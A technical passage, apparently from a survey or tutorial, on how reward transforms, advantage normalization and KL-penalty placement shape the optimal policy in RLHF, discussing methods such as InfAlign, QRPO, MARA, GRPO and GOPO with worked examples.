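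These theorems concern how quickly training improves the policy, not which optimum is right. Multiplying both the reward and β by 1,000 leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the gradients 1,000 times larger. It also raises the reward's variance without adding information about what raters value, so high variance isn't evidence that the gaps are correct.

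## Choosing a transform for a stated goal

Comparison data often leave the score gaps open, so a developer who trains with a KL penalty has to choose them, if only by accepting the reward model's raw scores. The formula for the tilted policy helps with this choice because it also works backwards. Write down the distribution p that training should produce, then solve for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( p(y) / π_ref(y) ) + constant

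Suppose the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ratios of target to reference probability are 0.2, 1 and 3, with natural logarithms of −1.61, 0 and 1.10. Using these logarithms as rewards makes the target policy optimal at β = 1. At β = 0.1, rewards a tenth as large give the same optimum.

An increasing transform of the scores can produce a target policy p only if the ratio p/π_ref rises with the score and is equal for tied outputs. A target with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has ratios of 1.2, 0.67 and 1, so its reward would have to rank output A first. No reward can produce a target that includes outputs the reference policy never generates.

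There are too many possible texts to list a target probability for each one, so the practical approach is to state a rule, such as "what the reference policy would write, given that the result is good", and derive the ratio of target to reference probability from it.

### Conditioning on a good output

By Bayes' rule, the reference policy's distribution over outputs that a rater would call good is

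p(y | good) = π_ref(y) · P(good | y) / P(good)

The ratio of the target policy to the reference policy is proportional to P(good | y), so the reward at β = 1 is log P(good | y), up to an additive constant. Wang and colleagues based their 2024 transform on this argument. At other values of β, the same reward gives a target proportional to π_ref(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β). At β = 1/3, for example, the target is the reference policy conditioned on three independent raters all calling the output good.

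If the reward model learned from individual good/bad labels, P(good | y) is simply σ(r(y)). A reward model trained on comparisons needs a definition of "good", and Wang and colleagues call an output good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference output. If that output has score r₀, the Bradley–Terry model gives P(good | y) = σ(r(y) − r₀), so the transformed reward is

log σ( r(y) − r₀ )

Subtracting r₀ also removes the per-prompt offset that comparisons can't determine.

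This centered log-sigmoid is almost a straight line with slope 1 well below r₀, and it levels off towards zero above it. With r₀ = 1 and β = 1, the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34, compared with 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 when it uses the raw scores. A very high r₀ would reproduce the raw-score policy because every output would be on the straight part, while a very low r₀ would leave the model close to the reference policy.

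Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two outputs that beat the reference output 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second output relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. A smaller β raises both factors to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.05 they become about 10²⁰ and 1.2.

They argue that if the reference output is already good, people would see little difference between the two, and that a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. The second argument is stronger, since win probabilities don't measure how much better an output is.

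Using the transform means deciding that beating the standard is enough, which suits harmlessness better than, say, a search for the best possible proof.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small PaLM-2 model for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness, using a range of KL weights. For helpfulness, r₀ was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two judges not used in training, a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM-2 model, compared the fine-tuned models with the starting model. By both judges, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every level of KL divergence. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the one used for fine-tuning, so the two may share some errors, but the prompted model doesn't have that weakness.

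Comparing at equal KL matters because a flattened reward needs a smaller β to move the policy equally far. At roughly equal KL, the transformed reward produced fewer very low scores and fewer very high ones. It also reduced list formatting and advice to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

An ablation on the helpfulness task tested the two parts of the transform separately. Centering alone changed nothing, as expected, because it only subtracts a constant on each prompt. The log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw reward. Without centering, r₀ is zero on every prompt, so the flattening starts too early on prompts where zero is a poor score and has no effect on prompts where zero is out of reach. The experiment therefore supports flattening the reward above a sensible reference value for each prompt, but not flattening in general.

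### Combining several rewards

The same derivation shows how to combine rewards. A developer may want outputs that are both helpful and harmless. If raters judge the two properties independently for any given output, the probability that it passes both tests is the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the two transformed rewards.

Suppose one output beats the reference output 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same total, so training on the sum favours neither. Their probabilities of beating the reference on both properties are 0.81 and 0.45, so at β = 1 training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the first output relative to the second by 1.8.

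Transforming rewards before adding them can change which output has the highest total, so it can affect even best-of-n, which ignores any increasing transform of a single score. Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in best-of-n with up to 191 samples per prompt and in reinforcement learning. They attribute the advantage at low KL, where the policy has had little chance to exploit the reward model, mainly to the better combination rule. The advantage was much larger at high KL because training on the raw sum also led to reward hacking.

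### Preparing a model for best-of-n or worst-of-n

A goal can also describe how outputs are selected after training. Many users draw N outputs and keep the best, while someone trying to break a model's safeguards may draw N and keep the most harmful. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains for such uses directly. Its objective is the probability that the output selected from the trained model beats one selected the same way from the reference model, minus the usual KL penalty on the trained model before selection.

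The optimum is provably always a tilted policy for some reward. The reward of an output is the rate at which the selected output's win rate rises as that output becomes more likely, measured at the optimum. This definition is circular because the reward depends on the policy it produces, and solving it directly would require working through every possible text.

Quantiles make the problem manageable. Best-of-N and worst-of-N use only ranks, so an output's quantile u can stand in for its score. Without ties, the reference policy's quantiles are spread evenly on every prompt, so developers can work out the transform once, by simulation, and reuse it. Let G(u) be the share of the trained policy's outputs with a quantile of at most u. The slopes of the ideal transforms are

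best-of-N: N² · u^(N−1) · G(u)^(N−1)

worst-of-N: N² · (1 − u)^(N−1) · (1 − G(u))^(N−1)

For N = 1 the slope is 1 everywhere, which gives the ordinary quantile reward. For best-of-4 at the start of training, when G(u) = u, the slope is 16u⁶. This is 8.5 at the 90th percentile but only 0.25 at the median, because a middling output is rarely the best of four. The worst-of-4 transform is the mirror image, with its slope concentrated mostly on the worst outputs.

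In simulations, e^(10u) did almost as well as the ideal transform for best-of-4, and −e^(−10u) did almost as well as the ideal one for worst-of-4. The plain quantile u and its logarithm did worse on both, although they are optimal or nearly optimal for a single draw.

Balashankar and colleagues then trained PaLM-2 models, estimating each quantile from 100 reference outputs per prompt. Compared with the best competing method, the exponential transforms raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization, and the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the outputs, and its judgments matched human preference labels about 77% of the time.

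Part of these gains probably comes from using quantiles or from the training procedure, rather than from the transform's shape. Even with no transform beyond the quantile itself, the new method beat the competing methods at ordinary win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. Those methods included reinforcement learning on raw scores and methods with different training algorithms.

Steep transforms also magnify estimation error. With 100 reference outputs, the estimated quantile of an output at the 95th percentile has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and an error of that size can change e^(10u) by more than 20%. All outputs that score above the whole sample get the same estimated quantile of 1, even though best-of-N is meant to find those outputs. As a defence, the worst-of-N version is further limited because it protects only against harm that the reward model detects, while an attacker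 selects for actual harm.

### Quantile rewards and the partition function

Evenly spread quantiles also give the partition function a simple formula. Rearranging the tilted policy gives

β · log( π\*(y) / π_ref(y) ) = r(y) − β · log Z

With a known Z, a single scored output shows exactly how much more or less likely it should become, so training can be a simple regression on existing data. DPO and similar methods don't know Z and need pairs of outputs to cancel it. Estimating Z from raw scores is hopeless when they have a long upper tail. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calculates that for normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a usable estimate at β = 0.1 would take around e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt. For the quantile reward, however,

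Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

When the reward is an output's quantile among reference outputs, an output becomes more likely only if its quantile exceeds β · log Z, which is the same on every prompt. At β = 0.1 this threshold is 0.77, so the top 23% of reference outputs gain probability, compared with only the top 5% at β = 0.01.

Applying a further transform f to the quantile changes the integrand of Z to exp(f(u)/β), but Z still does not depend on the prompt. The paper describes this as a way to give the reward any desired distribution. For example, the inverse of the normal distribution function makes the reference policy's rewards normally distributed, with Z = exp(1/(2β²)). Taking f(u) = log u gives Z = β/(β + 1) and the best-of-n policy.

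The choice of f matters less as β shrinks. The paper shows that if f is smooth and increasing, with a finite value and a positive slope at u = 1, the optimal policies for all such transforms converge once β is rescaled by that slope. This happens because a small β puts nearly all the probability on outputs close to the top, where any such f is approximately linear. The distance of an output's quantile from 1 then approximately follows an exponential distribution with mean β divided by the slope.

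The table shows win rates against the reference policy for three rewards. The slope of u² at u = 1 is 2, so its β is twice the value shown.

| Reward | Win rate at β = 0.1 | Win rate at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| u | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| log u | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| u² | 85.8% | 99.0% |

How small β must be depends on f. The slope of e^(10u) falls by almost two thirds between the top and the 90th percentile, so the function is close to a straight line over the policy's outputs only when the policy is concentrated well inside the top tenth. The exponential's shape still matters when the policy covers a wider range of outputs, which is why the convergence result is consistent with the InfAlign experiments. The result also describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. In preliminary experiments, replacing u with log u slightly reduced performance, and the paper suggests that different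 transforms can lead to different training dynamics.

The paper's method, QRPO, mostly did well against DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, QRPO's length-adjusted win rate with a Llama 8B model was 50.6% to DPO's 47.7% after training on one dataset, and 49.8% to 39.4% after training on another. With Mistral 7B, QRPO led 44.4% to 42.1% on the first dataset and the two tied at 38.8% on the second, but DPO was ahead on both without the length adjustment. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO's solutions passed 32.7% of tests on average and DPO's passed 30.2%.

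These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the quantile transform. DPO learns only from which of two outputs is better, while QRPO learns from the scores of individual outputs and uses a different loss. REBEL, another method in the study, is a closer comparison because it also uses a squared-error loss and the reward model's scores, though it still learns from pairs. QRPO beat it on all four length-adjusted comparisons. On the first chat dataset, QRPO used just one reference output per prompt, so the estimated quantile was always 0 or 1. Any finite increasing transform is affine on two values, so those results provide little evidence about the best shape for f.

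Quantiles also lose information as a model improves. Once nearly all its outputs beat the reference policy's, their quantiles are close to 1. The paper recommends updating the reference policy between rounds of training.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Researchers call it sharpening when training makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in several. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, from November 2026, derives rewards for a user who will make k attempts and needs only one to succeed.

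With a binary checker, the goal is to maximize the probability that at least one of k answers is correct, minus the KL penalty. The optimum is the ordinary tilted policy with a reward for correct answers of k · (1 − p)^(k−1) instead of 1, where p is the success rate at the optimum. This reward is the derivative with respect to p of 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success.

This moves pressure from easy prompts to hard ones. At β = 0.5, ordinary training would raise a 1% success rate to 7% and a 90% success rate to 98.5%. With k = 4, the optimal rates are 24% and 90.1%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time almost never fails four times in a row, so improving it further would gain little. Since the multiplier differs between prompts, no single transform of the scores 0 and 1 would have this effect.

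For graded scores, such as the share of tests that a program passes, the paper applies the same idea to quantiles. The goal is the highest expected quantile among k outputs, minus the penalty. Let g(u) be the ratio of the optimal policy to the reference policy at quantile u. At the optimum, the slope of log g(u) is k · G(u)^(k−1) / β. The slope of G is g, so integrating gives

g(u) = C + G(u)^k / β

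C is the constant for which G(1) = 1. Solving for the reward gives β · log g(u), and Z is exactly 1. C and G depend only on k and β, so one table of values works for every prompt.

The next table shows how many times its reference probability an output receives at β = 0.1.

| Reward | Worst output | Median | 90th percentile | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile (k = 1) | 0.0005 | 0.07 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
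| Log quantile | 0 | 0.01 | 3.8 | 11.0 |
| Best of k = 4 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

All three rewards make the best outputs ten or eleven times as likely, but only the last leaves weaker outputs at more than half their original probability. When a policy gets four attempts, some poor outputs are acceptable.

This difference persists at small β. At β = 0.001, the k = 4 policy still gives the worst outputs about 11% of their reference probability, while the k = 1 policy gives them essentially none. The convergence result for QRPO doesn't apply because it assumes f stays fixed as β shrinks, whereas this transform changes with β.

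InfAlign's best-of-N transform is also meant for users who keep the best of several outputs, but it is steeper. For four draws at the start of training, its slope is 16u⁶, compared with 4u³ here. InfAlign measures success against the best of four reference outputs, whereas this objective uses a single reference output. The steeper transform suits a developer who wants to beat a rival that also gets several attempts.

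The experiments come closer to isolating the transform than QRPO's do, because the baseline is the same algorithm with k = 1. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on LeetCode problems and tested it on harder, newer ones. With both algorithms they tried, k = 1 usually gave the largest gain on a single attempt, but k = 2 and k = 4 did better when the model had many attempts. Two models trained on maths with the binary version showed the same pattern on AIME 2026, a difficult maths competition. The method needs 30 reference outputs per prompt, which added at most about 5% to the time of one maths training run.

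The graded version assumes no ties, but test pass rates do have ties, so the formula is only approximate for them. The code results also come from a single model.

### Equal probability for tied outputs

Some goals are impossible with any increasing transform. For example, a developer might want all correct answers to be equally likely, but tied outputs keep their reference odds whatever f and β are. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model can lose variety even when training works perfectly, both for this reason and because a weak penalty magnifies tiny differences in score. At β = 0.001, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

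The forward KL penalty also leaves the odds between tied outputs unchanged, so switching to it doesn't solve the problem, even though it is often said to cover all the good outputs.

Working backwards shows what is missing. For two outputs to be equally likely under the ordinary KL penalty, their rewards must satisfy

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β · log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) )

To make two equally rewarded outputs equally likely under a KL-regularized policy, the reward must include a bonus for the less likely one that depends on its reference probability. If one correct proof is fifty times rarer than another under the reference policy, the bonus is 3.9β, or about 0.2 at β = 0.05.

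GX-Chen and colleagues turn this into a method called MARA, for mode-anchored reward augmentation. It sets a quality threshold τ and picks as an anchor the output z that has the highest reference probability among those scoring at least τ. Outputs below the threshold keep their rewards. Every output at or above it receives

r(z) + β · ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

Substituting this into the tilted policy cancels π_ref(y), so all outputs above the threshold become equally likely. For A, B and C with τ = 1 and β = 1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C's reward becomes 1.41. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.23, 0.38 and 0.38. C's higher original score no longer counts, so the threshold has to mark the point beyond which the developer is indifferent to higher scores.

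In experiments, MARA improved both the quality and the diversity of outputs from language models and from chemical language models, which write molecules as text. It did so without a separate measure of diversity and worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

MARA's target gives equal probability to every text above the threshold, so a proof that can be worded in many ways gets more total probability than one that can be worded in only a few. A long answer can easily have a log-probability 200 lower than a short one under the reference policy, which at β = 0.05 would make its bonus 10 points larger. MARA also removes the reference policy's influence among outputs above the threshold, so any gibberish that the reward model mistakenly scores above it gets the same target probability as a good answer.

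## Finding transforms built into the training code

Reinforcement learning code usually rescales rewards before using them, so a developer can end up training with a different transform from the one they chose. These rescaling steps go by the names normalization, whitening or variance reduction, and some are on by default.

Most such code computes an *advantage* for each sampled output and multiplies the gradient of the output's log-probability by it. A positive advantage makes the output more likely. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm, can use the reward itself as the advantage. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each output's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

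The table gives an order for inspecting the code. In the last column, the effective β is measured on the scale of the raw scores, assuming the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss with weight β.

| Step | Affine? | Varies by prompt? | Effect on the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | No, if scores cross the limit | Only some prompts reach the limit | Creates ties |
| Global whitening | Yes | No | Multiplies β by the batch standard deviation |
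| Per-prompt centering | Yes | Yes, by a constant | None |
| Division by the per-prompt standard deviation | Yes, while the deviation is fixed | Yes | Multiplies β by each prompt's standard deviation |
| Conversion to ranks | No | Yes | Removes all dependence on gaps |
| Placement of the KL term | Not a transform of the score | Yes, if a per-prompt division follows | Determines whether the division also rescales the penalty |

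Libraries can implement these steps differently under the same algorithm name. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documents a mean and standard deviation for each prompt's group, while the configuration table of AReaL, another training library, lists a batch-level mean and standard deviation for GRPO's advantages. Some steps happen outside the trainer. OpenRLHF can normalize rewards in the separate server that hosts the reward model, so someone reading only the training script would miss this step.

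### Clipping, whitening and centering

Clipping replaces every score beyond a limit with the limit. If the code clips all scores at 1, the tilted policy at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.27, 0.44 and 0.29, so B replaces C as the most likely output.

The clipping limit can be hard to find. Tianshou's *Extend and fix reward/return normalizations* (2023), an issue report for a general reinforcement learning library, reported that the return normalizer clipped at 10 by default and that users could not change this and probably didn't know about it. When clipping follows normalization, the limit in raw points also changes with the standard deviation. The clipping in GRPO's loss limits how much an update can change a token's probability and doesn't change the reward.

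Global whitening subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. A standard deviation of 2 halves every reward gap, which has the same effect as doubling β. The effective β is still the same for all prompts, but it drifts during training. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5, the effective β drops to a quarter without anyone editing the β setting.

Per-prompt centering subtracts a constant from all of a prompt's scores, so it doesn't affect the optimum unless a nonlinear step follows. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that when the advantage in a training update is c · (r − b), only the multiplier c changes the expected update, while the baseline b changes its variance. If the group mean includes the output's own score, the expected update is also multiplied by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size, but this factor is the same for every prompt.

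### Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation

Suppose two prompts each have two outputs that are equally likely under the reference policy. The first prompt's outputs score 0 and 1, and the second's score 0 and 4, so the standard deviations under the reference policy are 0.5 and 2. The table shows the tilted policy at β = 1 and uses these standard deviations.

| Scores used | Better output, prompt 1 | Better output, prompt 2 | Effective β, prompts 1 and 2 |
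|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 73% | 98% | 1 and 1 |
| Divided by the batch standard deviation (1.64) | 65% | 92% | 1.64 and 1.64 |
| Divided by each prompt's standard deviation | 88% | 88% | 0.5 and 2 |

Standardizing rewards within each prompt turns both gaps into 2. Relative to the raw scores, this makes the KL penalty four times as heavy on the second prompt as on the first, and no single β applied to the raw scores can reproduce that.

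Whether this helps depends on why the spreads differ. If the reward model compresses its scores on some prompts for no good reason, standardizing corrects this. For instance, it would have undone the thousandfold shrinking in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. But if the second prompt really has more at stake, standardizing discards that information.

Real training code recomputes the standard deviation from the current model's outputs. As the model favours the better output more, the standard deviation falls and the effective penalty weakens. With groups of eight, the expected reward update balances the penalty when the probability of the better output reaches about 91% on both prompts. With the exact standard deviation, which very large groups approach, the reward update always exceeds the penalty at β = 1, so that probability goes to 100%.

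Small groups also make standardization nonlinear, because an extreme score inflates the standard deviation it is divided by. No standardized score in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight outputs. A score of either 10 or 1,000 among seven zeros becomes 2.65.

At the other extreme, standardizing magnifies near-ties. Code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and *AutoRule* (2025) gives OpenRLHF's as 10⁻⁹. If half of a group scores 0.500 and the other half 0.501, their advantages are almost exactly −1 and 1, the same as for scores of 0 and 100. *AutoRule* also subtracts a length penalty from the reward, so when the outputs for a prompt otherwise tie, a difference of a few tokens could produce full-sized advantages.

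Several libraries let users change or remove the divisor. In Hugging Face's trainer, `scale_rewards=False` turns off the division, and `scale_rewards="batch"` keeps the group mean but divides by the batch standard deviation. SWIFT's *REINFORCE++* also describes the batch option. In verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo` controls whether the division is applied. Hugging Face warns that without the division, the size of each update depends directly on the raw reward scale.

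### Transforms of a prompt's success probability

With a binary reward, dividing by the standard deviation amounts to transforming the prompt's *success probability* t, the chance that the model answers it correctly. As with the reward for the best of k attempts, no transform of the scores 0 and 1 can have the same effect, because each prompt's weight depends on t, which the code estimates from the group.

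Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular algorithms maximize the average of h(t) over prompts, for different increasing functions h. REINFORCE follows the gradient of t. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct answers, in effect divides that gradient by t, giving roughly the gradient of log t. GRPO divides the gradient of t by the standard deviation of a binary reward, √(t(1 − t)), giving roughly the gradient of 2 · arcsin √t.

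The slope of h is the weight an algorithm gives to a small improvement on a prompt. The last column uses Davis and Recht's exact formulas for a finite number of samples.

| Algorithm | Maximizes | Weight at t = 0.05 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0.95 | At t = 0.05 with 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | t | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | about log t | 20 | 2 | 1.05 | 6.7 |
| GRPO | about 2 · arcsin √t | 4.59 | 2 | 4.59 | 2.5 |

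For one prompt without a KL penalty, the three objectives agree, because whatever raises t also raises h(t). They also agree across many prompts if the model can reach t = 1 on all of them. They differ when the model's limited capacity forces a trade-off between prompts. Suppose a small update raises the success probability on a hard prompt from 0.05 but lowers it on another prompt from 0.5. For each point gained on the hard prompt, the update improves the REINFORCE objective if the other prompt loses less than 1 point, the GRPO objective if it loses less than about 2.3, and log t if it loses less than 10. Ordinal data can't determine which of these trade-offs is right.

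With a KL penalty in the loss, the agreement no longer holds even on a single prompt, because the effective β becomes β divided by the slope of h. For GRPO this is β · √(t(1 − t)), again β times the prompt's standard deviation.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h over t itself. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard classifier losses, where the better one depends on the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log t, the objective ordinary supervised training would use if it were possible here. It also notes that GRPO's weight rises again as t approaches 1, so very easy prompts get extra weight. Its method averages over only the successful outputs and uses a baseline to reduce noise.

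In its largest experiments, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, this method matched or beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, the model it trained was also more likely than both the GRPO model and the untrained one to succeed at least once in many attempts. With a smaller model trained on a fixed set of school maths problems, the method was slower at first and overtook the alternatives only after about 30 passes through the data. So the choice of h can matter a good deal in practice, even among objectives that share an optimum for a sufficiently flexible model.

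### Conversion to ranks

Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, replace GRPO's standardized scores with ranks. In a group of G outputs, the best gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2 and the others are evenly spaced between them:

A = 2 − 4 · (rank − 1)/(G − 1)

The argument for GOPO is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of two outputs is more reliable than the gap between them. If four outputs score 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 5, GOPO gives them −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, the same values it would give to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. GRPO gives the first set −0.58, −0.58, −0.57 and 1.73. GOPO therefore discards the fact that one output is far ahead and the other three are nearly tied. Like GRPO, it also discards the overall spread of the prompt's scores.

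If there are no ties, an output's average advantage is 4F − 2, where F is the share of the *current* model's outputs that score lower. The quantile reward u instead compares the output with those of the fixed reference policy. When each individual output is very unlikely, training on the advantage 4F − 2 with an ordinary KL penalty has the same optimum as training on the reward 4u with a forward KL penalty. At β = 1, the best outputs become 13 times as likely as under the reference, and the median output about half as likely.

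The experiments compared GOPO with GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of three sizes, with eight outputs per prompt. GPT-5 judged pairs of outputs on five criteria, and the majority decided the winner. The table gives GOPO's win rates against GRPO at the same training step, on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on chat (UltraChat). The ranges cover all reported checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

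| Model | Task | Range of win rates | Last checkpoint, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TL;DR | 51–62% | 58% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | UltraChat | 47–57% | 50% |
| Qwen3-4B | TL;DR | 46–60% | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | UltraChat | 47–60% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | TL;DR | 52–61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | UltraChat | 46–59% | 56% |

GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps, but part of this speedup may come from larger updates. With eight outputs, the mean squared advantage is 1.71 for GOPO and 1 for GRPO, and Choi, Saha and colleagues connect the larger updates to a faster rise in KL divergence. With the KL penalty in the loss, larger advantages also act like a smaller β. When GOPO first matched GRPO's best validation reward, its outputs won only 50–53% of comparisons with the final GRPO model's outputs. The results support ranks as a workable replacement for scores,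 but they don't separate the effect of discarding the gaps between scores from the effect of changing the scale of the advantages.

Ranking also requires a single score, so if a program must pass many tests, the code has to combine the results first. That step is another place to look for a hidden transform. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, avoid a combined score. They rank one output above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. In a small programming task with 60 tests, their method reached a 90% success probability in all 15 runs, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO reached it within 512,000 programs in 7 of 15 runs when the reward was the share of tests passed, and in none when only perfect programs were rewarded. Their loss differs from GRPO's, but their own method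 was also less reliable when it ranked programs by the share of tests passed.

### Where the KL penalty enters

The last check is whether the code applies a KL penalty at all, and whether it does so before or after dividing by a standard deviation σ. Hugging Face sets the penalty coefficient β to 0 by default. RLinf, another library, has a KL coefficient for REINFORCE++ that is separate from the one in the loss. If both are active and the code divides the penalized reward by σ, the effective β is the coefficient in the reward plus σ times the coefficient in the loss.

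Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, analyse subtracting the KL penalty from a binary reward and then standardizing the result. They take GRPO's intended objective to be 2 · arcsin √p − β · KL, where p is the success probability, so the KL gradient should have weight β on every prompt. Standardizing multiplies that weight by about 1/√(p(1 − p)), if we ignore the penalty's small contribution to the standard deviation. This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.59 at p = 0.05, so a β of 0.01 acts like 0.02 and 0.046 respectively.

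This weighting is wrong only relative to the arcsine objective. The division multiplies the reward gradient by the same factor, so the balance between reward and penalty on each prompt stays at β, as the ordinary KL-regularized objective requires. For a developer who wants the tilted policy on raw rewards, the penalty in the loss has the wrong weight, with an effective β of 0.5β at p = 0.5 and 0.22β at p = 0.05.

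Putting the penalty inside a standardized reward causes a more serious practical problem when every output in a group is wrong. GRPO normally makes no reward update for such a group. With the penalty inside the reward, the outputs still differ in their KL terms, and dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales those differences to unit standard deviation. β cancels out, so lowering it doesn't help. With the groups of five used in these experiments, this would affect 77% of groups at p = 0.05. A similar problem arises near the tilted policy, where the penalized reward is almost equal for all outputs and the division magnifies the remaining differences.

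Yao and colleagues found that training collapsed with this placement on all three Qwen3 models they tried. *ARES* (2025) also argues that merging the penalty into the reward makes the advantages noisier, and that a separate loss term avoids this.

Their alternative standardizes the verifier's reward first and then subtracts a penalty from each token's advantage. The penalty covers that token and all later ones, because an early token affects which tokens follow. With this method, the largest model (30 billion parameters) had a 64% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts on AIME 2024, compared with 51% for a penalty in the loss and 53% for no penalty. On the same test, the 4-billion-parameter model did better with the penalty in the loss (47%) than with the alternative (41%).

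A penalty in the loss can also fail silently. When the current model generates the samples, the plain log ratio log(π/π_ref) gives the right KL value on average, but its gradient averages to zero. If the code differentiates it directly as a loss term, the training log will show a sensible KL estimate even though the penalty does not, on average, push the model towards the reference. Half the squared log ratio gives a biased KL value, but its average gradient is correct for each token's own KL term.

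## Testing how a transform changed the trained policy

The code shows which transform was used in training, but not how much it changed the model. Training with and without the transform while keeping everything else the same, including β, is an unfair comparison because β has a meaning only relative to the reward's scale. For outputs A, B and C at β = 1, squaring the scores raises the mean raw score from 1.35 to 1.85, but training on the raw scores with β = 0.40 reaches the same KL divergence and a mean raw score of 1.86.

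Comparing the runs at equal KL is fairer. A positive affine transform then makes no difference, since training on the raw reward with a different β gives the same policies. Any remaining difference comes from the transform's shape.

### Comparing runs at equal KL

1. Choose the evaluation measures before training, including at least one that doesn't use the training reward.
2. Train both versions at several values of β, with the same starting model, prompts and number of samples, and with more than one random seed.
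3. Sample from each trained model on held-out prompts. Score the outputs with the raw reward and the other measures, and estimate the KL divergence from the reference.
4. Plot each measure against KL, and compare the two curves only where both versions have runs.

Beirami and colleagues describe such curves as the usual way to compare alignment methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used them to compare a new algorithm with PPO, a standard one, and found that the differences on both datasets looked mostly like noise. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) found a clearer difference, with its method earning more reward at lower KL than competing methods on all three datasets.

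Estimating the KL divergence takes as much care as measuring the reward. The simplest estimate averages log(π/π_ref) over sampled outputs, but it is noisy for long texts. A Rao–Blackwellized estimate replaces each sampled token's log ratio with its exact average over every possible next token. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) used both estimates in the training penalty and found that the Rao–Blackwellized one made training more reliable. The samples must also come from the policy being measured, and sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens, gives outputs from a different policy.

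The usual KL formula for best-of-n is only an upper bound, so plotting it can make the method look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the KL using the selected output's probability under the reference policy.

### The highest raw reward at a given KL

Let π\* be the tilted policy for the raw reward at some β, and let d be its KL divergence from the reference. The identity used to derive the tilted policy gives, for any other policy π,

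E_π\*[r] − E_π[r] = β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β · ( d − KL(π ‖ π_ref) )

If π is no further from the reference than π\* is, neither term on the right is negative, so π can't get more raw reward than π\*. If both have the same KL from the reference, the second term is zero, and π gets exactly β · KL(π ‖ π\*) less raw reward. Choi and colleagues prove the same result and call the tilted policies the KL-regularized frontier.

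A non-affine transform changes the ratios between score gaps, so its optimal policy differs from every tilt on the raw scores. Its expected raw reward is therefore lower than that of the raw tilt with the same KL. For A, B and C, the raw tilt at β = 1 has a KL of about 0.323 and an expected raw reward of 1.350. The squared-score tilt needs a β of about 2.2 to reach that KL, and its expected raw reward is 1.332. The difference of 0.018 matches the KL divergence between the two policies.

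*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) shows that the identity also holds for averages over prompts, so the result does too. It therefore covers transforms that are affine on each prompt but use different scales. In the previous section's example, the two equally likely outputs score 0 and 1 on the first prompt and 0 and 4 on the second. Dividing the rewards by each prompt's standard deviation gives a policy that produces the better output 88% of the time on both prompts, with an average KL of 0.328 and an average raw reward of 2.20. The raw tilt with the same average KL, at a β of about 1.13, has an average raw reward of 2.30 because more of its KL comes from the second prompt, where the rewards differ more.

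A developer who uses a non-affine transform therefore has to justify it by some other measure, or by an effect on training that the theory of optimal policies doesn't cover.

### Recovering the reward that training optimized

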